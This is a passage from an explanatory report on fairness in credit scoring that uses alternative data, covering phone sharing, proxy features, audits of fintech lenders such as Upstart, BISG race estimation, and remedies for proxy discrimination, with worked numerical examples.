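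If the lender does accept shared phones, the calls, places and apps it scores may mostly belong to a woman's husband or brother, so his behaviour can raise or lower her score however careful she is. Sharing a phone also makes women look like irregular users. Among Pakistani women who use mobile internet, 94% of those with their own internet phone go online every day, compared with 48% of those without one. A model that rewards steady use would penalise the women without one, although their irregular use reflects their access to a phone more than their likelihood of repaying.

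Björkegren and Grissen argue that phone sharing need not bias the score, as long as people share phones in the same way when the lender trains the model and when it uses it. Their argument holds for the average account owner, whom their phone company cared about because the owner had to pay the bill. It is much weaker when a lender scores a woman who borrows the phone from its owner, and it fails if a lender trains a model where most people have their own phones and then uses it where families share them. The opposite problem arises when one person splits her calls between SIM cards from two companies, since each company sees only part of her record.

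A woman can have a phone to herself and still lack a record in her own name. GSMA counts people as owners if they are the only or main user of a SIM card, regardless of who registered it. If a husband registered the card his wife uses, the phone company records her years of regular top-ups under his name. A lender that checks her identity card against the company's files will find that the names don't match and will either refuse her or treat her as a new customer. Her husband could use her record to borrow. The phone-ownership figures don't measure how often this happens, so to find out, a lender would need to compare the names on its applications with the names on the SIM cards.

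### Do women get worse scores?

The few published figures on lenders that use this sort of data mostly favor women. Singhal and ElShazly report that at Eshandi, a Zambian lender that scores mobile money records, women score slightly higher than men and are more likely to get repeat loans. At Vexi, a Mexican card issuer that looks at typing patterns, a survey of more than 3,000 customers showed that women's average credit limits became higher than men's over time. Singhal and ElShazly also found that lenders rarely give their models the applicant's sex.

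But these figures cover only customers and include no approval rates. Women who have their own phone and a mobile money account may be better off or more used to managing money than women who don't, so their good results are weak evidence about women the lender refused or never reached. A higher limit after several years may likewise reflect which customers stayed with the company.

The evidence suggests that wrong or missing data are a bigger danger for women than a model that infers their sex. In the German and South American samples, sex hardly predicted default, so a stand-in for it would have done little to improve a model's predictions. Neither study could show what happens to people who apply on a relative's phone. A lender that removed every feature correlated with sex would still score women who apply this way partly on someone else's behavior.

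### Friends and personality tests

Some lenders have looked at applicants' friends as well as their own behavior. If people tend to befriend members of their own ethnic group, a count of an applicant's friends who have defaulted partly measures that group's default rate. It could lower the score of someone who has always repaid. Björkegren and Grissen had the records to build such features but chose not to, because they were reluctant to let a person's contacts affect her chance of a loan. They used only simple measures, such as the number of contacts, that ignored who the contacts were.

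Social media posts can be just as revealing. Berg and colleagues mention a lender called Pentaquark whose model rejected applicants who wrote a lot about their souls on Facebook. The lender's theory was that these people worried about what would happen in thirty years and neglected everyday details. People who write about their souls are often religious, so the rule comes close to penalizing religion directly, whether or not the theory is true.

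According to research that Björkegren and Grissen cite, psychometric tests can predict repayment for people with and without bank accounts. The tests have a clearer connection to repayment than phone records do, but they take more of each applicant's time. A test could disadvantage people who answer in a second language or find its examples unfamiliar. On a shared phone, the lender also can't be sure who answered.

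### What a loan app may read

Since Kelly and Mirpourian made their list in 2020, lenders have lost access to some of this data. In 2022 India's central bank told lenders to stop their apps from reading borrowers' files, contact lists and call logs. Apps may still ask for one-time access to the camera, microphone or location when they need it to sign up a customer. In 2023 Google barred personal loan apps in its Play store from reading contacts, photos and precise location. Part of the reason was that some lenders had used contacts and photos to shame borrowers who paid late. Fair scoring was not the main aim, but the limits remove some of the most likely proxies for ethnicity and religion.

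Both limits leave other data available to lenders' apps. An app can still record the phone's model and how the applicant fills in its form. The limits also apply only to what an app reads from the handset. A phone company that scores its subscribers already has their call records and the towers their phones connected to.

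## Who gains and who loses when fintech lenders use these data?

Whether a group gains depends on what one measures, because a lender may refuse its members more often than other people and still charge those it approves too little for their risk. The most detailed audit of a US fintech lender found that, given how often they defaulted, Black borrowers and men paid slightly too little for their loans and women paid slightly too much. Upstart's records show that people with short credit histories, degrees and salaried jobs gained approvals, while some older people without degrees lost them. Several well-known studies of unequal lending didn't involve alternative data.

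### What one lender earned from each group

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (revised June 2026), Coots, Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that an unnamed US fintech platform made in 2019. The platform's software approves and prices loans automatically, using both ordinary and alternative data. The platform gave the researchers every feature its model used, each borrower's monthly repayments and its target return on each loan. Outsiders rarely get all of this. Because the law bars such lenders from recording race or sex, the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, using BISG, and sex from first names.

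The auditors used a profit test that the economist Gary Becker devised. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, and the extra interest covers the losses from their extra defaults, so the lender should earn about the same return from every group. If it earns more from one group, it has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

A lender with the same costs as the one that approved Ruth spends $10 a year for each $100 it lends, plus $70 whenever a borrower defaults. If it believes a group has a 5% risk of default, it must charge 14.2% interest to break even. At that rate, it makes a profit of about 84 cents on each $100 if the group's true risk is 4%, and loses about 84 cents if the true risk is 6%.

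The auditors pooled each group's loans and calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth what the platform lent. A loan with a 70% chance of belonging to a Black borrower counted as 0.7 of a loan to a Black borrower.

| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate | Platform's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
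| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Men defaulted more often than women but paid almost the same interest rate. Black borrowers likewise defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid about the same rate. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers on average, but the difference in their default rates would have justified a larger gap. Still, a rate that is low for the risk does little to help borrowers who can't repay the loan.

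### Why the returns differed

The platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, as cautious lenders often do. Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest targets, so under its own plan the platform should have earned slightly more from them. Lower targets therefore don't explain lower returns from these groups.

Another possibility was that Black applicants and men were better at turning down expensive offers. Only about 15% of the platform's approved applicants accept a loan, so this could matter a lot. The auditors used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The gaps between groups remained, but the estimate is rough because the auditors had to predict returns on loans that nobody took out.

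The more likely explanation is that the platform misjudged risk. It withheld its risk scores, so the auditors trained a substitute model on the same features, without race or sex. The substitute's predicted default rates matched the actual rates for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but were clearly too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women.

Errors in a substitute model don't prove that the platform's model made the same ones, but interest rates offer another check. If the platform charges more as predicted risk rises, borrowers who pay the same rate should have roughly the same predicted risk. At any given rate, though, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. This is good evidence that the platform's scores were wrong in the same directions.

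The audit doesn't show that alternative data caused these errors, because it didn't compare the platform's model with one that lacked such data. Research that Coots and colleagues cite found that ordinary credit scores also underestimate risk for Black borrowers and overestimate it for women. One possible reason is that no feature records whether an applicant has relatives who could help in a bad month. Borrowers were also repaying these loans during the pandemic. If it hurt Black borrowers' finances more than their records would have suggested, some of the gap in returns reflects events that no lender could have foreseen.

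### What would happen if the model knew race and sex?

The auditors then gave the substitute model the estimates of race and sex. Its AUC barely moved, from 0.665 to 0.667, but its predictions now matched actual default rates in every group. The AUC barely moved because it measures only how the model ranks borrowers. Raising the predicted risk of all Black borrowers by a point or two hardly affects that ranking, but it changes the price of every loan they receive.

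| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Down about 3 points | Up 0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | Up about 1 point | Little change |
| Men | Down about 0.5 points | Up 0.3 points |
| Women | Up about 1.5 points | Little change |

More accurate prices would therefore hurt Black applicants as a group. They would also hurt individual Black applicants who are as safe as their records suggest, since the model would raise their predicted risk along with other Black applicants'. Women would gain, mainly because more of them would be approved.

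US law forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way. With the features this platform had, a lender could either ignore race and sex or charge equally risky people the same price, but not both. A new feature might remove the conflict if it captured whatever makes the groups' default rates differ. The auditors didn't know what that feature would be or whether a lender could collect it.

A little evidence on differences by sex comes from a large Mexican lender that relied on alternative data. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) found that records from a delivery app predicted repayment well for people who had never borrowed. Training separate models for men and women made credit allocation fairer, with little effect on accuracy.

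### Who gets approved

The profit test covers only people who got loans. The best source of evidence on approvals is *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022), which analyzes 770,523 loans that Upstart arranged between 2014 and early 2021. Carmichael worked at Upstart, which supplied the data under an agreement meant to protect the researchers' independence. The borrowers had an average credit score of 653 and paid an average interest rate of 22%.

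To estimate what a conventional lender would have done with the same applicants, the researchers used a benchmark that Upstart developed in coordination with the CFPB, a logistic regression on more than 1,400 credit bureau features plus income and loan amount. The benchmark rejects anyone whose risk calls for an interest rate above about 36%. According to the published version of *Invisible Primes*, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates. The 2022 draft contains several larger figures that are hard to reconcile, so the published range is safer to use.

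How much borrowers appear to gain depends heavily on the benchmark. The researchers also obtained the lending rules of a large US bank, a simple grid of credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. Under those rules, the bank would have refused every Upstart borrower with a credit score below 660. Upstart's marketing also relies on a hypothetical comparison. Goldschein's *How Upstart Works* reports that the Upstart model's interest rates are 33.1% lower than a traditional model's. A cut of that size would lower a 30% rate to about 20%, but only for a borrower whose alternative was a lender like the benchmark.

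Alternative data accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between the benchmark and Upstart's model. The benchmark had an AUC of 0.60. Adding education, job type, industry, loan purpose and the device used to apply raised it to 0.64, and Upstart's more complex model reached 0.66. The public dispute over Upstart was about colleges, but the applicant's device could change a score by at least as much. Among applicants with similar credit files, the device or technology could move the predicted chance of default by up to 4.7 percentage points, education by up to 4.2 and job type by up to 2.8, against an average prediction of 22%.

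The borrowers who gained were "invisible primes", people with thin credit files and low credit scores but a low risk of default. They were more likely to have advanced degrees and salaried jobs. Gains were also larger in counties with more minority residents, renters and immigrants. This is weak evidence that minority borrowers gained, because the people who gained in a mostly Black county could still have been mostly white. Upstart's monitor later found a persistent approval gap for Black applicants.

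Upstart's model refused some people whom the benchmark would have approved. Di Maggio and colleagues found that, compared with the winners, these people were older, had longer credit histories and were less likely to have a college degree or to have applied on a computer. The model might refuse a 62-year-old electrician who has paid her bills for decades and approve a 27-year-old accountant with a short file. The accountant may well be the safer borrower, but part of the burden of the new data falls on older people, whom the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects.

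Upstart earned slightly more on loans to people with low scores than on its other loans, so it did not appear to be sacrificing profit to grow. The borrowers seem to have benefited too. Upstart does not lend to anyone whose debt payments exceed half of their income, so the researchers compared people just above and just below that limit, who should be similar except that only those below it can get a loan. Those below it went on to miss fewer credit card payments and were more likely to get a mortgage. The draft's estimates of these benefits vary widely by method, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

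### Mortgages and ordinary credit data

Three other studies often cited in arguments about fintech lending examined mortgages, and none tested alternative data. They are still useful because they separate the effects of the algorithm, the data and the lender.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on US mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. A machine-learning model might treat groups differently because it combines other features into a proxy for race, or because it fits the true relationship between those features and default more closely. The closer fit explained most of the change.

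A model that fits the data more closely can favor one group even if none of its variables stand in for a protected characteristic. Suppose that people who spend 20%, 30% and 40% of their income on debt have true default risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With equal numbers at each level, a straight-line model predicts 1%, 5% and 9%. A flexible model predicts all three risks correctly, which lowers the predicted risk for people in the middle and raises it for everyone else. A group with few people in the middle therefore gains less, whatever the race of its members.

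Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records and a marketing database, and tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a common credit score, predicted default. Its AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for other applicants. If the AUC were 0.80 for other applicants, it would be about 0.73 or 0.74 for these groups.

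Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but the difference in accuracy between groups hardly shrank. About half of that difference came from the contents of credit files, such as few loans, short histories, past defaults or only one or two kinds of credit. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to approve in the first place.

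This is the best argument for looking beyond the credit file, and it fits the finding that most of Upstart's gain in accuracy came from new data. But equally precise scores were an assumption of the simulation, which did not specify the data needed to achieve them. Real data may help much less. In FinRegLab's large test, adding bank transactions to bureau data barely changed the racial gap in approvals.

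In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied lenders using the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy many US mortgages, take on the risk of default. The companies charge for that risk according to a published schedule based largely on the applicant's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers fall in the same place on the schedule, the lender bears the same default risk on both, and that risk can't explain why one pays a higher interest rate.

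Black and Latino borrowers did pay more, over $450 million a year in total across these loans and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. In a 2019 version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated the difference in interest rates on home-purchase loans at 0.079 percentage points, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Fintech lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans sold to the two companies, and smaller on some FHA loans. Borrowers can pay fees up front to lower their interest rate. If white borrowers do so more often, the difference in rates overstates the difference in total cost.

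### How the measures conflict

These results cover different loans and answer different questions.

| Study | Loans | Alternative data? | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* | Personal | Yes, but not tested separately | Lender's return | Lower on Black borrowers and men, higher on women |
| Di Maggio and colleagues | Personal | Yes | Approvals and interest rates | People with thin files gain; some older people without degrees lose |
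| Fuster and colleagues | Mortgages | No | Predicted risk | Black and Hispanic borrowers less likely to gain from machine learning |
| Blattner and Nelson | Mortgages | No | Accuracy of credit scores | Lower for minority and low-income applicants |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Mortgages | Not tested | Interest rates at equal credit risk | Higher for Black and Latino borrowers |

The audit found prices that were too low for Black borrowers, while the mortgage pricing study found prices that were too high. Both can be true because the lenders set prices differently. The audited platform used its own predictions of default risk, which were too low for Black borrowers. A mortgage lender that sells its loans bears little default risk, so it can't undercharge people by misjudging that risk, but it can still charge more to people who don't shop around.

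A group can also have noisy scores and underpriced loans at the same time. Suppose a model assigns a 6% risk to everyone in a group, while the true risk is 4% for half of them and 10% for the other half. The average risk is 7%, so the group as a whole pays too little. With the costs used earlier, everyone pays 15.1%, but the safer half should pay 13.3% and the riskier half 18.9%. An auditor who looks only at returns on loans to the group will conclude that it benefits, although half of its members overpay.

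Even a lender with perfect information can't satisfy every measure of fairness when groups differ in risk. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Group A has 600 people with a 2% risk of default, 200 with 8% and 200 with 20%. Group B has 200, 300 and 500 people at the same risk levels. The lender knows each person's risk exactly, refuses anyone above 10% and charges everyone else the interest rate at which it breaks even on their loan.

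| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80% | 50% |
| Approved, among people who would repay | 83% | 54% |
| Default rate among borrowers | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Average interest rate | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Lender's profit | 0 | 0 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated and the lender earns the same from both groups, so it passes a profit test. But the adverse impact ratio is 0.63. The lender also fails Hardt, Price and Srebro's equal opportunity standard, which requires it to approve the same share of good payers in each group.

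Comparing default rates would be misleading here too. Both groups faced the same cut-off, but Group B's borrowers default more often because Group B has more people just below it. Its higher default rate could wrongly suggest that the lender gave it easier terms. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, and it is why Coots and colleagues compared returns instead.

To equalize approvals, the lender could accept 300 people from group B with a 20% risk of default. If it charged them 17%, like its other riskier borrowers, it would lose about $10 a year on every $100 lent. If it charged them the 30% it needs to break even, group B's average interest rate would rise to 20.5%, and many of the new borrowers would default. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, and for people near the cut-off, the answer may depend on whether a 30% loan is better than none.

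### The people who were refused

A profit test can miss discrimination in approvals. If a lender refused half of its Black applicants at random and priced loans to the other half correctly, it would earn the same return from Black borrowers as from everyone else. The auditors acknowledge this limit, and their later data include refused applications but no repayment records for them. So the cheap loans that Black borrowers received are not evidence that the platform was fair in refusing other Black applicants. In the grocery example, the lender refused most of group G even though it underestimated the group's average risk.

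*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (2023), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimated that Black applicants were 2.9 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be denied a mortgage. The gap was 2.2 points for Asian applicants and 1.5 for Latino applicants, in a sample where lenders denied only 3.8% of applications. Gaps of that size deserve investigation, but they don't show how many of the people denied would have repaid.

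Researchers have some ways to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans. Di Maggio and colleagues followed people whom Upstart had refused but who got a personal loan elsewhere. Over the next year, these people did worse financially than Upstart's borrowers, which suggests that the model had detected real risk. But their loans may have cost more, and higher payments can themselves cause defaults. This method also leaves out people who couldn't borrow anywhere, who are often the people alternative data is supposed to help.

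Blattner and Nelson also used periods when banks relaxed their standards. US regulators examine whether banks serve their whole communities, and banks tend to lend more just before an examination. Suppose a bank normally approves 500 applicants, of whom 10 default, but approves 520 before an examination, of whom 12 default. The 20 extra borrowers have a default rate of 10%, compared with the usual 2%, so the bank had good reason to consider them riskier. If only 2% of them had defaulted, the bank's screening would have been useless near the approval cut-off. The method works only for applicants near that cut-off.

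A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the people it normally refuses. The South American phone company did something similar when it offered monthly plans to customers with bad credit records or none. If a lender with the costs used earlier lent $1,000 each at 17% to 1,000 people it would normally refuse, and their true risk of default was 15%, it would lose about $60,000 in a year and about 150 borrowers would default. But the lender would find out whether its model was wrong about particular groups, which neither the audit nor the Upstart study could establish for people who were refused.

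## How can a lender test for proxies when it does not record race?

Most US lenders have to estimate race before they can test for proxies. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race and ethnicity, but the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bar other lenders from asking. Those lenders usually use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which turns a surname and an address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. A lender can use these estimates to find single features that reveal a group, though errors in the estimates can shrink or widen the measured gaps between groups. Combinations of features are much harder to test, and people still have to judge how strong a link is too strong.

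### Estimating race from a name and an address

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the method. The analyst first looks up the surname in a Census Bureau list of 151,671 names, which covers about 90% of the population and gives the racial makeup of the people with each name. For example, 73% of people called Smith are white. The analyst then finds the applicant's census block group, a small cluster of blocks, and calculates what share of each group's national adult population lives there. Bayes' rule combines the two:

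P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here *s* is the surname, *g* is the place and *r* is one group. The sum runs over all groups *r′*, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth's surname is Smith and, to keep the arithmetic short, that the 27% of Smiths who aren't white are all Black. Her block group is home to 900 of the country's 30 million Black adults (30 per million) and 300 of its 150 million white adults (2 per million). Her probability of being Black is

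(0.27 × 30) / (0.27 × 30 + 0.73 × 2) ≈ 85%

If she moved to a block group with 300 Black and 900 white adults, it would fall to 38%.

BISG assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this is often implausible, since relatives who share a surname may live near each other. A version called BIFSG adds first names and makes the same assumption about them.

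The CFPB checked BISG against 190,435 mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. Its AUC for telling members of a group from nonmembers was between 0.94 and 0.97 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but only 0.68 for Native American and multiracial applicants. The check also left out about 12% of the original sample, almost entirely because the applicants' surnames weren't on the list that BISG uses.

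### How the errors change a measured gap

Some analysts turn the probabilities into labels, for example by counting everyone above 80% as a member of the group. In the CFPB's sample, this rule classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, although 11,073 had described themselves that way. Adding up the probabilities instead gave 11,516, which is much closer.

Labels also put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes the groups look more alike. Xin and colleagues used BIFSG to assign 1.85 million North Carolina voters to their most likely group, then compared the labels with the race the voters had reported. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% were Black, but the method labeled 32% of all Black voters as white.

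Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. If it mislabeled applicants between these two groups at the rates found in North Carolina, 23% of the applicants it labeled Black would be white, and 11% of those it labeled white would be Black. It would measure approval rates of about 44.5% for applicants labeled Black and 57.8% for those labeled white, so the ratio would appear to be 0.77 and the gap 13 points instead of 20. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai show in *ℓBISG* (2026) that labels shrink the gap within an area even if every probability is correct, provided surname doesn't affect the outcome once race and place are known.

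Errors can also widen the measured gap, because they depend on where people live. BISG is more likely to label a person Black in a mostly Black neighborhood. If a lender refuses more people there for any reason, white residents whom BISG labels Black add to the apparent refusals of Black applicants. In a prosperous white suburb, Black residents whom BISG labels white add to the apparent approvals of white applicants.

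Xin and colleagues found both effects when they matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. The table shows how much more per month each group paid than white voters. The middle column shows only the effect of putting people in the wrong groups.

| Group | Reported race | Wrong groups only | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
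| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Wrong labels alone would have reduced the measured premium gap for Black voters by about a third, but errors linked to geography increased it by more than that. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). These premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so the study is close to a worst case for geographic errors. These errors probably matter less for a lender that relies mainly on applicants' own bank transactions.

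An analyst can avoid labels by using the probabilities as weights, as Coots and colleagues did in their audit. But weights can also hide a gap. If every applicant had a 50% probability of being Black, the weighted approval rates of Black and white applicants would be identical, whatever the true rates were. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that under realistic assumptions, estimates based on either labels or weights do not converge on the true gap as the sample grows. Even a lender with millions of applications could therefore get a very precise estimate that is wrong.

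Chasalow and colleagues favor a correction called BIRDiE, which in effect compares people in the same area whose surnames are associated with different races. It assumes that surnames affect the outcome only through race and place. This assumption is reasonable for a lender that ignores names, but less reasonable when one census category combines people with different names and finances, such as Vietnamese and Indian Americans.

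### Measuring what a feature reveals

Once a lender has estimates of race, it can test whether its features act as proxies for race. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 200 belonged to an ethnic group, G, and 160 shopped at a certain grocery chain. Of those shoppers, 120 belonged to G.

The correlation between shopping there and belonging to G is 0.60. Mutual information, another common measure, is how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing where people shop removes about 29% of the uncertainty about who belongs to G.

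Both measures average over all applicants, so they can miss a value that is very revealing but rare. Suppose eight of the 1,000 applicants donate to a particular temple, and all eight belong to G. The correlation between donating and belonging to G is only 0.18, even though every donor is a member. Sharma found a similar problem in US census data. Listing the United States as native country had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than listing China, India or Vietnam, because those three countries were rare in the data.

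A lender can instead train a model to predict group membership from all its features together, as Upstart's monitor did for age and sex. This can detect complex proxies, such as the combination of age and attendance at a formerly all-male school. But a successful prediction shows only that the information is somewhere in the data, so the lender still won't know what to change. With nearly 2,000 features, such a model will almost always succeed to some extent.

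Sharma, who works at Upstart, proposes a test for single features that catches rare values. The lender divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bands of income, and finds the region where the group makes up the largest share of applicants. It flags the feature as a proxy if that share reaches the threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. B says how many times more common a region must be among members of the group than among everyone else.

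In the grocery example, 60% of G shop at the chain, compared with 5% of the other applicants, so shopping there is 12 times as common in G. With B set at 12 and π at 0.2, the threshold is

T = (12 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 12 × 0.2) = 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75

Exactly 75% of the shoppers belong to G, so the test just flags the feature.

Using B treats large and small groups alike. If a lender instead flagged any region where a group made up at least 95% of applicants, the region would have to be at least 19 times as common among the group's members as among other applicants if the group made up half of all applicants, and 614 times as common if it made up 3%.

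But the result depends heavily on the lender's choice of B. If B is 19, the value Sharma uses as an illustration in his simulations, the threshold in the example rises to 0.83, and the grocery feature passes even though it created the whole gap in approvals. If B is 3, which he uses for a census example, the threshold falls to 0.43.

A small region can also contain a high share of G by chance. If a lender divided the 1,000 applicants at random into 200 groups of five, it should expect at least one group to contain four or five members of G. Sharma therefore recommends that lenders allow a margin for sampling error and apply a correction when they test many regions.

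A lender that estimates race also needs to correct for errors in the estimates. Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to G averages 0.9 for members of G and 0.1 for everyone else. The grocery shoppers then appear to be 70% G (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and the feature passes unless the lender lowers the threshold to 0.70. This correction requires a sample of people whose race is known, and it fails if the feature overlaps with the information used to estimate race. For example, a lender can't reliably use BISG to test a ZIP code, because BISG uses the applicant's address to estimate race.

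These tests all measure how well a feature reveals a person's group. To learn whether the model uses the feature as a proxy for that group, the lender still has to check whether the feature predicts default among people in the same group.

### Dropping or adjusting the feature

The simplest remedy is to drop the feature. In a drop-one analysis, the lender removes one feature, retrains the model, and records the change in accuracy and in the gap between groups, then restores the feature and repeats with the next. Dropping the grocery feature works well because it closes the approval gap and removes only information about ethnicity.

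Drop-one analysis fails when two features carry the same information. Suppose the lender also knows who uses a certain money-transfer company, and that company's customers are the same 160 people who shop at the grocery chain. When the lender drops the grocery feature, the model uses the money-transfer feature instead and the gap stays the same. The gap also stays the same when the lender drops only the money-transfer feature, so the lender concludes that neither feature matters. Dropping features in pairs would reveal the problem, but with 1,976 features the lender would have to train almost two million models. For this reason, some practitioners interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* consider drop-one analysis out of date.

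A lender that drops every feature correlated with race can lose a lot of useful information. In *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, Lam (2024) took data from a national survey of mortgage borrowers and removed race and every feature whose correlation with being Black was above 0.05 or below -0.05. That eliminated 89 of 1,012 features, and the model became significantly less accurate at predicting default.

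A lender can adjust a feature so that it reveals less, instead of dropping it, as Upstart did when it capped graduation year. Sharma automates this with an adjuster that uses an applicant's other features to calculate a correction to the suspect one. He trains it to lower the group's largest share in any region. The adjuster needs estimates of race during training, but not when the lender scores an applicant.

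In Sharma's simulations, strongly predictive proxies kept 68% to 90% of their added accuracy after adjustment. He also tested the adjuster on California census data by predicting who earned more than $50,000. Low education was a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race". One adjustment cut the group's largest share in any region from 29% to 16%, close to its overall share of about 12%, and kept about three-quarters of the 0.010 that education had added to the AUC. This test does not show how well the method would work on loan defaults.

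Accuracy that survives an adjustment may still be illegitimate. For example, any predictive power the grocery feature retained would still come from ethnicity. Sharma also acknowledges that several features can each pass his test but together reveal a group. The adjuster doesn't solve this, because it draws its corrections from those other features.

### Scoring everyone as if they were white

Lam proposes a remedy based on causal inference, the study of how to distinguish causation from correlation. The lender includes race when training the model, so the model does not have to infer it from other features. When scoring applicants, the lender enters the same race, such as white, for everyone.

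In the grocery example, a model trained with group membership estimates a 15% risk for members of G and a 5% risk for everyone else, wherever they shop. If the lender scores everyone as a nonmember, all 1,000 applicants get a predicted risk of 5% and the gap disappears. The true average is 7%, so the lender would have to raise every prediction by two points to avoid losing money. In the income example, the model estimates a 22.3% risk for low earners in either group. Scoring everyone as a nonmember therefore doesn't change the predictions, and the lender still refuses most of G.

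The method therefore distinguishes a proxy from a feature that itself affects repayment, which Sharma's test can't do. That doesn't mean, as Lam suggests, that the method also prevents disparate impact, because the income gap remains. The method can also make predictions less accurate for particular groups. In Coots and colleagues' audit, a model without race already underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and scoring everyone as white would probably have increased the error.

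This method appears to reduce overall accuracy only slightly. In Lam's test on the mortgage survey, it recovered most of the AUC that the model lost when he removed race and the 89 features.

A more serious limit is that the training data must include people of different races with the same feature values. Very few white people attend historically Black colleges, so a model can't learn what attending one would imply about a white applicant. Lam's solution is to delete such values, which is manageable for single features but harder for proxies that combine several. Even if every college, age band and ZIP code includes both Black and white borrowers, some combinations of the three will include only one group, and the model will have to extrapolate.

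Errors in estimated race also weaken the method. If the training data label some members of G as nonmembers, the grocery feature still helps identify them, so the model gives it some weight. Lam concedes that US rules may not currently allow lenders to use race this way.

### Searching for a better model

The fourth remedy is to train many models and look for a less discriminatory alternative, one that predicts about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Lenders with broad search programs build thousands of candidates by varying the features and settings, discard any whose performance falls more than 1% or 2% short, and choose the fairest of the rest. They can keep applicants' race out of the models and use it only to compare the finished ones.

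*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that lenders with few resources compare different kinds of model, such as logistic regression and decision trees, before tuning the settings of any one kind. A lender can also penalize a model during training for gaps between groups. In earlier work on mortgages, Samad's organization, the National Fair Housing Alliance, reported that such a method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without loss of accuracy.

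The lender chooses in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Even a 1% loss can be large compared with what new data adds. For Zhao and Cochran's machine-learning model on bureau data, a 1% loss would be about 0.009 of AUC, more than four times what bank transactions added.

Because this method compares the models' results, it can reduce the harm from a complex proxy even if nobody identifies the proxy. But a lender that looks only at approvals may leave the proxy in place. Suppose the lender in the grocery example finds a version of its system with a cut-off of 13%. It approves everyone, so the adverse impact ratio is 1.0. But with the costs used earlier, it charges the chain's shoppers about 21.4% interest and everyone else about 15.1%. The 40 shoppers outside G should pay 14.2%, because their risk is only 5%.

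A search can also select a candidate whose measured ratio is high by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true ratio of 0.80, and chance moves each measured ratio independently by about 0.02. The best candidate will appear to have a ratio of about 0.86. The lender needs to test that candidate again on applicants it didn't use in the search.

Knowing when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model is also hard. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses the objection that a search could go on forever by developing a way to estimate the benefit of further searching. In a simple case, where a lender generates models at random by the same process, the chance that the next one beats all the earlier ones is 1 in 11 after ten models and 1 in 1,001 after a thousand. Even then, a different kind of model or new data could produce a better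 one.

### Choices that a test can't make

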